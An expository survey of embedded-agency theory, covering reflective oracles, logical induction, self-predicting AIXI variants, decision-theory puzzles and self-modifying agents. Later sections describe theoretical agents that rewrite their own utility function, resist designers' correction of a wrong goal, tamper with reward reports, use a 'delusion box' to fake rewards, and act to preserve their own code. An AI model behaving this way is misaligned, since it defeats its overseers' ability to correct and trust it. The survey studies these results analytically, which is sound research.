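Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use them to decide in general whether other programs halt. A program that could do so would be able to work out the limit-computable oracle's answer to a query about that program, and then do the opposite with certainty. The randomness in the oracle's answers leaves out just enough information to prevent this.

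Leike and colleagues then considered the class of all environments that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. This class contains the ideal Bayesian agents that use it as their hypothesis class, so such an agent can assign positive probability to a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and colleagues later found that the 2016 work had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original game-theory problem, and they supplied one. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give a grain of truth to agents that predict their own actions.

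Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good decisions. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats "heads, heads, tails" and wins whenever the coins match. The other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round if it noticed the pattern and played the opposite. Neither ever experiments, because each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine would end all its rewards. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this by picking a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore enough for their play to approach a Nash equilibrium.

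All the agents must also consult the same oracle. When drivers choose a side of the road, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so if two drivers consulted different oracles, one could expect the other to keep left while the other expected the first to keep right. The theory assumes a shared oracle and doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to agree on one.

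### What remains unsolved for agents with limited computation

Reflective oracles handle self-reference but don't account for computation time. The oracle answers every query at once, however much work an ordinary computer would need to approximate the answer. An agent using one would have no reason to consider how long to think, so the theory can't describe Soares's agent and its overheating processor. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agents, partly because its limit-computable oracle suggests a way to approximate the agent. They also consider its unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

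Taylor has raised a related objection. With a reflective oracle, a weak agent can look up the probabilities of a stronger agent's actions. A real agent can't do this, so a theory of bounded agents has to explain how a small computation can form reasonable beliefs about a larger one. An agent needs such beliefs about its future self if it expects to have more time or better hardware later.

An agent may know its own source code exactly and still be unsure what the code will do, because it hasn't had time to work it out. This is called **logical uncertainty**. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, since an ideal Bayesian already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Building an ordinary Bayesian that learns mathematics by proving theorems doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently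 rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts with probabilities that don't agree with those consequences and updates on each new proof, its probabilities can swing back and forth without ever becoming reasonable.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several co-authors introduced in 2016, relaxes the usual standard for good beliefs. Under that standard, an agent should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and a common argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept such a set. An agent with limited time can't meet this standard, because someone who has done more calculation can always find such bets. Logical induction requires the agent to resist only betting strategies that someone could work out quickly.

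Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to a ten-hour search finding a plan. Someone who had already run the search could win money from the robot, but that wouldn't count against the robot's beliefs. If such searches failed nine times out of ten, however, a gambler could profit repeatedly just by betting on failure. The robot would have to learn the pattern and lower its estimate without running the searches first.

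This suggests how an agent could have a useful self-model despite its limited size and time. It could store its exact source code, which takes little space, and estimate what the code will do instead of simulating it. But logical induction doesn't yet make this practical. Its algorithm is computable but extremely slow, and its main guarantees are about the long run, not about how good the agent's beliefs are by the time it has to act. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt. An agent that tried to prove its own reliability, rather than just estimate it, would also face the Löbian obstacle, a limit on a formal system's ability to prove that whatever it proves is true.

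## Predicting one's own actions and still choosing among them

An agent that can estimate what its own program will do can use that estimate when it plans. For example, a robot that expects to misread a map later can choose an easier route now. But the agent also has to choose its current action, and a confident prediction of that choice can interfere with making it. Three designs based on AIXI predict their own actions, but they differ in what the agent may conclude from those actions and in how far ahead it plans.

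### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans all its later actions in advance and assumes that it will carry out the plan, so it never needs to predict itself. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace most of this planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two separate sets of beliefs. One is about the environment, as in AIXI. The other is about which policy the agent is running, and it gives a probability for each possible next action:

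ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω_π(h) · π(a | h)

Here ω_π(h) is the weight of policy π after the agent has updated on the actions in history h. For each action it could take now, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would receive if it took that action and then behaved as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it optimises only its present action.

The agent chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the behaviour ζ predicted. The choice then becomes part of the history, so ζ gradually learns to predict these improvements. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

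One assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Catt et al. didn't construct a suitable class of policies, but Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. later did, using reflective oracles. Another assumption concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that this second assumption essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

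Suppose staying is worth 6, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. AIXI would jump in and swim. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 50% probability to swimming after it jumps, it values jumping at 5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

The same caution is useful to an agent that really can't rely on itself. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn from experience to stay out. Wyeth suspects some trade-off between the two cases is unavoidable. Wyeth also tried to prove that a self-predicting agent does almost as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing well, but has since marked the proof as broken.

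### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, has a single set of hypotheses, each a program that generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The agent computes the probability of each percept given the history and its latest action, then plans ahead much as AIXI does.

This apparently small change can stop the agent from learning a simple environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and each percept is a copy of the last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept never converges to 1. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. AIXI's probability for the whole run stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, so its predictions converge.

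Normalising joint AIXI's predictions removes this failure. As with AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and normalising them means dividing each by their sum. If joint AIXI gave 0.6 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalisation would raise the 0.6 to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

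Together, the two theorems imply that in the copying environment, ordinary joint AIXI keeps giving too much probability to the sequence ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong percept. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as the probability of death, so on their interpretation the agent overestimates its chance of dying.

The negative theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The harmful sequence must be uncomputable, and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also think the positive theorem is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, although this is an open question.

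### How an action becomes evidence

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use one set of beliefs for everything, but the hypotheses are universes, and the class is rich enough to include the universe that contains the agent. Let w(λ | h) be the agent's probability for universe λ after history h. The agent updates it twice in each step, first on its own action a and then on the percept e:

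w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

Here ρ is the average of the universes' predictions, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call ρ(a | h) the self-model and ρ(e | h, a) the environment model. A decoupled agent updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts. An embedded agent also gives more weight to universes in which its latest action was likely, which can change what it expects to perceive.

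Suppose a factory has installed the same program in all its robots, either a careful one or a hasty one. A careful robot takes a safe detour 90% of the time, and a hasty robot does so 20% of the time. One robot doesn't know which program it has and gives each a probability of 0.5. A second robot, in another building, faces the same choice of route. The table shows how the first robot's choice affects its beliefs.

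| First robot's action | Probability of the careful program | Probability that the second robot takes the detour | The same probability if the first robot's beliefs are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Takes the detour | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Takes the direct route | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The first robot does not affect the second, but its action is evidence about the program they share. Self-AIXI would miss this because it uses its actions only to learn about its own policy.

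Meulemans and colleagues measure such a connection by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of its policy and its environment. In the factory example, the universe in which both robots are careful has a weight of 1/2, but the product is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the similarity is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The agent's total prediction loss is then guaranteed to be at most 1 bit with joint beliefs and at most 2 bits with separate ones, though the actual losses could be equal. Joint beliefs can also mislead. If the factory had mixed the two programs, the first robot could never learn this, because it gave that possibility no weight.

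An embedded agent acts exactly like a decoupled agent if its initial beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours connecting these beliefs, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits as describing one with two different agents. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's separate beliefs about its policy and its environment agree with a single set of joint beliefs up to a constant factor. Either kind of agent could therefore learn to predict much as the other does, but if the constant is large, the choice of design could still matter for a long time.

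| | Self-AIXI | Joint AIXI | Embedded Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Policies and, separately, environments | Programs that generate actions and percepts together | Universes |
| Do its own actions change its beliefs about the environment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do its hypotheses include its own behaviour? | Yes, with a reflective oracle | No | Yes, with a reflective oracle or a similar device |
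| Planning | One step, then self-prediction | All later steps | All later steps, or a few and then self-prediction |

### When a model is certain of the choice

To compare its options, an embedded agent needs ρ(e | h, a) for every action a, including those it won't take. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(e | a) = P(e and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it won't take action a, both P(e and a) and P(a) are zero, and the formula gives 0/0. The agent may predict its future perfectly and still have no basis for judging whether its choice is good. The joint model of the reset-and-hold controller had the same problem.

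An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse, because it may reach a definite but absurd conclusion about the action it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the **five-and-ten problem**, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the $5 leads to x, and taking the $10 leads to y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

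This looks safe, but if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has four steps:

1. If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5.
2. Both halves of S would then be true. The agent would get $5, and in logic any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false.
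3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's logical system can prove this fact.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S.

The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, so more time to think won't help. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first would take the $10 in this simple universe. But in a universe that is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be shorter than an accurate one.

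Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that people don't fully understand how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will be unable to choose the larger bill. A person who knows she will take the $10 may also believe something odd about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because she is already making the better choice. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option and keeps the agent from choosing it.

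Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by requiring a **grain of uncertainty**, meaning that the agent gives every possible history and action a positive probability. The designer can easily ensure this by having the agent consider one universe in which all actions and percepts are random. Every conditional probability is then defined, though its value may not be sensible.

For example, suppose an agent gives 99.9% of its weight to a universe in which it takes the $5 and receives $5. The rest goes to a random universe, in which it takes either bill and then receives $0, $5 or $10 with equal probability. If it considers taking the $10, only the random universe is compatible with that action, so it expects $5. It also expects $5 from taking the $5, so it has no reason to change its choice.

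Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which an agent's slight uncertainty about its own action is harmful. The agent nearly always takes the left-hand path and would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Such damage would probably cause other malfunctions too, so the agent expects a terrible outcome from taking the right-hand path. It may keep going left for this reason alone, even if the right-hand path is better.

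An agent that read its own source code could become almost certain of its future decisions. Wyeth notes that a universal prior with a reflective oracle never gives a finite history zero probability, so the agent would never divide by zero. But it is still an open question what happens when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero.

Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action. The agent must not know when it is about to do so, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. A suitable rule is to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The agent can then correct many false beliefs about untaken actions, but it can also learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. A single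 random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or might excuse it. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would never get the job if its code made it steal whenever it could.

### Disconnecting the agent's outputs

McCarthy and Hayes, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's options without considering which ones it will take. They represent the world as a system of connected machines, one of which is the agent. To find out what the agent can do, they replace its outputs with signals from outside the system. The agent can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it.

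In their example, one machine's state is a number that starts at 0. A second machine sends it a 2 on the first step and a 1 on each later step, and the first machine adds each number to its total. A third machine is connected to the first but sends nothing. The first machine's state therefore goes from 0 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and will never be 1. The second machine can still put it in state 1, because it could send a 1 on the first step, but the third can't, because its signals could only add to the 2 from the second.

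This method solves the five-and-ten problem. If someone disconnects the agent's output and feeds in "take the $10", the agent gets $10. McCarthy and Hayes think an agent should use this notion of "can" when it decides by reasoning, because it hasn't yet computed what it will do.

What a person can do depends on where one draws the boundary between the person and the outside world. If the boundary is at the joints, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If it is at the nerves leading to the muscles, the person can't jump that high but can ride a unicycle without having learned. If it is at an imaginary "organ of will" that only makes decisions, a person who doesn't know the President's private telephone number can't dial it. McCarthy and Hayes accept all three notions of "can" as useful for different purposes.

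It also depends on how one divides the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one machine and all the bodies as another. They argue that few systems can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so it would be very unusual for a system to split like this in two different ways. They conclude that the ordinary division into separate people and things has an objective, preferred status.

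The ordinary division between agent and environment works less well for some embedded agents. Soares's agent affects its prizes through its processor's heat, which isn't on any output line. Two robots with the same program may always make the same decision without exchanging signals, so it isn't obvious whether to cut one robot's outputs or both. Demski and Garrabrant add that whoever describes a decision problem from outside has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe. An agent inside the universe can't simply observe that separation, and most of the difficulty is in finding it.

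### Whether to predict a choice while making it

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is still choosing among. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wyeth applies the phrase to AIXI.

One argument for this view concerns bets, which philosophers often use to measure probabilities. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that pays $6 if it takes the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill. The agent could then take the $5 and collect $11, more than the $10 it would otherwise have chosen. Its willingness to accept the bet wouldn't measure how likely it had thought it was to take the $5, because the bet itself made that choice worthwhile. A second argument is that an agent doesn't need probabilities for its own actions. To choose between the bills, it only needs to know what each would bring.

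Critics can reply that a bet of one cent wouldn't change the choice, and that a belief can exist even if bets are a poor way to measure it. Agents also have to predict their later choices, as the swimmer and the cleaning robot do. Levi and Spohn can accept this, because their objection applies only to the options the agent is now considering.

McCarthy and Hayes's view is harder to defend for an agent that knows its own code. An ideal Bayesian with that knowledge would already know its own action, and could avoid predicting it only by ignoring something it knew. An agent with limited time might not have worked out its decision yet, as they suppose, but it could still make a reasonable guess from what it had done in similar situations.

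The ideal embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues follows Levi and Spohn when it plans, ignoring its self-model and comparing only what would follow from each action. It departs from their view when it learns, because to use its own action as evidence, it must know how likely that action was in each universe. Spohn's later work is closer to this approach, and Meulemans and colleagues draw on his idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which a player's beliefs about the other players' actions may depend on the player's own action.

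### Causal and evidential choice

In **evidential decision theory**, an agent takes the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. In **causal decision theory**, it counts only what the action would bring about. For the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, the two theories differ only in the weights that the agent gives to universes when it considers an action:

- Evidential prediction: Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)
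- Causal prediction: Σ_λ w(λ | h) · λ(e | h, a)

When considering an action, the evidential agent first updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it would take that action. The causal agent keeps its beliefs unchanged and imagines that someone has set its action from outside, much as McCarthy and Hayes do when they disconnect an agent's outputs.

Suppose the first factory robot will receive a bonus of 10 if the second robot takes the detour. Apart from the bonus, the direct route is worth 2 more to the first robot than the detour. An evidential robot expects a bonus of about 7.7 if it takes the detour and 2.8 if it doesn't, so it takes the detour. A causal robot expects a bonus of 5.5 either way, so it takes the direct route.

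A causal theorist would object that the factory installed the second robot's program long ago, so the first robot is giving up 2 for evidence about that program without changing it. An evidential theorist would reply that robots that take the detour get the bonus more often. If the first robot already knows its own program, its action gives it no further information about the second robot, and both theories recommend the direct route.

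Meulemans and colleagues use evidential choice because it allows forms of cooperation that causal choice doesn't, and because it suits current AI models that predict text or events. These models estimate conditional probabilities but can't easily represent interventions. The second reason is practical and doesn't settle which theory is correct.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an intermediate version of joint AIXI that weights its hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. They say it seems to give some weight to both theories but judges them by causal standards. This version gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI gives it, so it would learn the copying environment that defeats ordinary joint AIXI.

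### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The best-known case in which the theories disagree is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each twin chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the first twin's payoff.

| | Second twin cooperates | Second twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| First twin cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First twin defects | 5 | 1 |

A causal agent gives the other twin some probability q of cooperating, and q doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is. Even if the agent is certain that the two choices will match, it treats the other twin's choice as fixed and reasons that defecting adds 2 to its own payoff if the other twin cooperates and 1 if the other twin defects.

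An evidential agent considers the probability p that the twins will make the same choice. If it cooperates, the other twin cooperates with probability p, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p. If it defects, the other twin defects with probability p, so defecting has an expected payoff of p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if 3p > 5 − 4p, which is true when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, which raise the threshold to 75%.

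An agent could learn from repeated play how similar the other agent is. Suppose two identical evidential agents play many rounds, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with a 10% probability that the other is its exact copy, and otherwise expects the other to toss a fair coin in every round. Since they are identical, their moves always match, and every match doubles the odds each agent assigns to the other being its copy.

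| Matching rounds so far | Probability of an exact copy | Probability that the next moves match | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | Cooperate |

They cooperate from the fourth round onwards, while two causal agents with the same beliefs would defect forever. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, the other agent might instead be an unrelated one that always defects for its own reasons. A long run of mutual defection can't rule this out, so even identical agents defect forever unless they start with a strong enough belief that they face a copy. With the paper's payoffs, the initial probability of a copy must exceed m/(1 + m), where m is the probability that an unrelated agent would always defect in return. For example, it must exceed 20% if m is 25%.

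Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. In such an equilibrium, each agent acts as well as it can according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of this kind, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that twins will cooperate.

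It is also unclear how far this reasoning extends to agents that are similar but not identical. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat itself as controlling an exact copy's choice completely, with its control dropping off sharply for less similar agents. They leave open how to make the idea precise.

Twins that have become certain to cooperate face the problem of zero probability again, because the ordinary conditional probability of what would happen if one of them defected is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues supply one by using a series of models in which the twins only ever defect together, with a small probability that shrinks to zero. In each of these models, an agent that defects gets 1 instead of 3. But another series, in which only the agent itself ever defects, approaches the same certainty of cooperation, and there the agent would get 5 for defecting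 and should do so. Twins that never defect can't learn from experience which series is right.

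## Judging changes to one's own code

An agent that can predict its own actions can also predict how it would act with a different program or a faster processor. It needs such predictions to decide whether an upgrade is worthwhile or how badly damage would affect it. AIXI would assign no value to a faster processor, because its planning formula already assumes that it will find the best action at every later step.

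### Estimating the value of a larger computer

Suppose a delivery robot has time to compare 1,000 routes each morning, and someone offers it a processor that could compare a million. The upgrade is worth the difference between the best route in the larger search and the best in the smaller one. To calculate this exactly, the robot would have to run the larger search, which it can't do without the upgrade.

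Hibbard argues that an agent with limited resources can't calculate what it would calculate with greater ones, and that the environment keeps changing while the agent slowly simulates a larger machine. The usual planning equations also can't represent a more accurate model, a new sensor or a new arm, because they evaluate the whole future with the agent's present model and its present sets of observations and actions.

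The robot may not need an exact answer, though. Hibbard cites work by Ferreira showing that a chess program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. Someone who knows this relationship can estimate how well a deeper-searching program will play before anyone builds it, without knowing what moves it will make.

Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposed an agent that learns relationships of this kind from its own record. In the version in Hibbard's later book, the agent looks back at each of its earlier actions and calculates how much utility followed. If uⱼ is the utility at step j, γ is the discount factor and t is the present step, the value it records for its action at step i is:

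vᵢ = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The denominator corrects for the record stopping at step t. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earned a steady 0.6 per step after adding memory would record a value of 6 for that action, whether the record covered ten steps or a hundred. If it had earned 0.4 per step after declining the memory, it would record 4. The agent learns to predict these values from its actions, and then takes the action with the highest predicted value. It doesn't plan beyond that action, so it doesn't need to assume what form it will have later. The design assigns a value of zero to any action that seems to have made people easier to please, to stop the agent from raising its score that way.

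This self-model predicts only how much the agent will achieve after each action, including with better hardware or after damage. It has no variables for code or circuits. Hibbard argues that the self-model is not circular, because an agent with a limited history learns only an approximate model of itself.

An agent could also use the same model to detect that another agent is predicting it. Hibbard simulated repeated games of matching pennies between two players that used tables to learn each other's habits. Each player's table grew when the player won and shrank when the player lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. A player that chooses at random wins half its games against any opponent. Hibbard therefore lets the self-modelling agent act at random, which it would do if it predicted low values for all definite actions.

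The main weakness of the design is that it relies on the agent's experience with similar changes. A robot that has added memory three times can reasonably estimate the value of a fourth addition, but its record would be a poor guide to the value of completely rewriting its planning routine. It also can't learn from an upgrade that destroys it.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which changes to itself an ideal agent would choose if it had no limits on computation. In their model, each action combines an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy that will select the agent's next action. An agent that chooses its current policy again leaves itself unchanged. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, and its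 next policy is whatever is best according to that function.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A Q-learning agent changes how it responds to a situation as it gains experience, but the rule that maps its complete history to an action stays the same.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves, and whose utility is the reward it receives for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let uₜ be its present utility function, uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ the utility function and policy it will have after this action, and V(π) the value of the later future if policy π makes the choices. The three possible calculations are:

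- **Hedonistic:** the expected value of uₜ₊₁ + γV(π). The agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have by then.
- **Ignorant:** the expected value of uₜ + γV(π). The agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy π will keep making the choices, whatever policy it has named.
- **Realistic:** the expected value of uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁). The agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and predicts that the policy it has named will make the choices.

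Suppose the agent has ten equally important games left, and the best possible policy wins 60% of them. A rewrite during the first game takes effect from the second. If the agent changes its goal to "always 1", it has no reason to win and resigns every later game. It could also replace its policy with one that moves at random and wins 10% of the time. The table shows the value of each choice under each calculation.

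| Rewrite | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Goal becomes "always 1" | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Policy becomes random moves | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because its new utility function will give every game a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this rewrite is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any environment. Its later behavior is harder to predict. The agent might not care if someone switched it off, or it might act only to survive and keep its maximum utility, and could then be hard to control.

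The ignorant agent gives every rewrite the same value, so it has no incentive to change itself, but it could install the random policy by accident and lose most of its games. It would prefer the move that installs this policy if that move also slightly improved its chances in the first game. Everitt and colleagues say that dualistic agents are typically ignorant in this sense, so their result is similar to the anvil argument, but formal. They add that an agent whose world-model includes self-modification could still use the ignorant calculation. A self-model therefore protects an agent only if the agent uses it to work out which policy will make its later choices.

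The realistic agent makes neither rewrite. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will serve its original goal equally well in every situation it actually reaches. Choosing a next policy that would act worse lowers the value of the current action, so an optimal agent never does it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as installing a program that behaves the same way.

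In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proved that an agent will keep its policy if it changes policy only for a strict improvement. This result is weaker than it looks because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it also holds for ignorant agents. In the table, an ignorant agent that resolved ties in favour of "none" would keep its program only because of that rule. The theorem about realistic agents holds however they resolve ties.

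The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent's self-model must be correct from the start, so that it knows what each rewrite would do. Its percepts and utility also can't depend directly on its code, which excludes the Botworld game in which a robot gets a reward only if its program is "do nothing ever". A realistic agent in that game would have good reason to rewrite itself. The agent's first policy is also already the best one, so it has nothing to gain from any rewrite. The theorem shows that the ability to rewrite itself doesn't harm such an agent, but it doesn't show how a less capable agent could use that ability to improve.

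If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its wins, because tampering changes the agent's percepts but not its utility function.

### Agents that are only nearly rational

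A real agent sometimes chooses an action that is slightly worse than the best one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the guarantee for realistic agents can then fail badly. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ). If an ε-optimiser can rewrite itself, then by step t its current policy may have become worse than its original one by as much as:

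min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

This bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as γ^(t−1)δ at the first step. An ε-optimiser can accept it as long as γ^(t−1)δ is no more than ε, so the permitted loss grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest loss possible.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01. The agent can earn at most 10, so at the start it is within 0.1% of the best possible result.

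| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. At each step it can take a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0, and each policy specifies the next in a long series. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 onwards. Discounted to the first step, this loss is less than 0.01. If someone restored the original policy at step 67, the agent would take the good action for another 66 steps.

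If an agent can't rewrite itself and its policy is within ε of the best after every history, it never falls more than ε behind. The harm in the example therefore comes from the chain of rewrites. A more patient agent deteriorates later. With γ at 0.99 and the same initial error of 0.1%, the bound doesn't allow a total loss until step 689.

Tětek and colleagues accept that the agent has done nothing wrong by its own standards, since it gives almost no weight to step 67. But they point out that designers may add a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. People who still depend on the agent at step 67 will care about its performance then.

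Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice in this model. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10 when γ is 0.9. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent never adopts a policy that is worse according to its own slightly mistaken goal or beliefs.

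These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every nearly rational agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time, that rewrites have no direct effect on the environment, and that nobody can correct the agent. They limit the size of its errors but don't specify how often errors of each size occur. Their agent is dualistic too, and rewrites itself through special actions. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, since its reasoning about those errors could also be wrong.

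### Which agents protect their code

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) compares several kinds of ideal agent that can modify their own code, in environments that can read the code but not change it. The paper poses a problem called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent can get its largest reward only by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

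A utility maximiser should accept a genuine offer, but if it is mistaken about the offer, it can't correct the mistake afterwards. Suppose an agent now gets 0.6 per step, and accepting would give it 1 per step forever if the offer is genuine and nothing if it isn't. A realistic agent should accept only if it is more than 60% sure the offer is genuine. An agent can therefore be "mortal" even if only the agent itself can change its code.

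In their companion paper on delusion and survival, Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code. They gave the agent a "delusion box", which lets it replace its percepts with any others it chooses. They compared agents with four different goals, mostly through informal arguments rather than proofs.

A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise earn an average of 0.6, it does this by the time it is about 71% sure the box exists. From then on, the main threat to its reward is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only other program it could become is a simpleton that always sets the reward to 0. The agent then receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

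Agents that seek a goal or try to predict their percepts also have reason to use the box. But using it usually means replacing real information with invented information, which leaves them unable to see threats to their code. Such an agent might hide or remove the threats before using the box, or it might pursue its goal in the real environment instead. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from percepts it has invented. It keeps investigating the world as its designers intended, although the risk of losing its code makes it more cautious.

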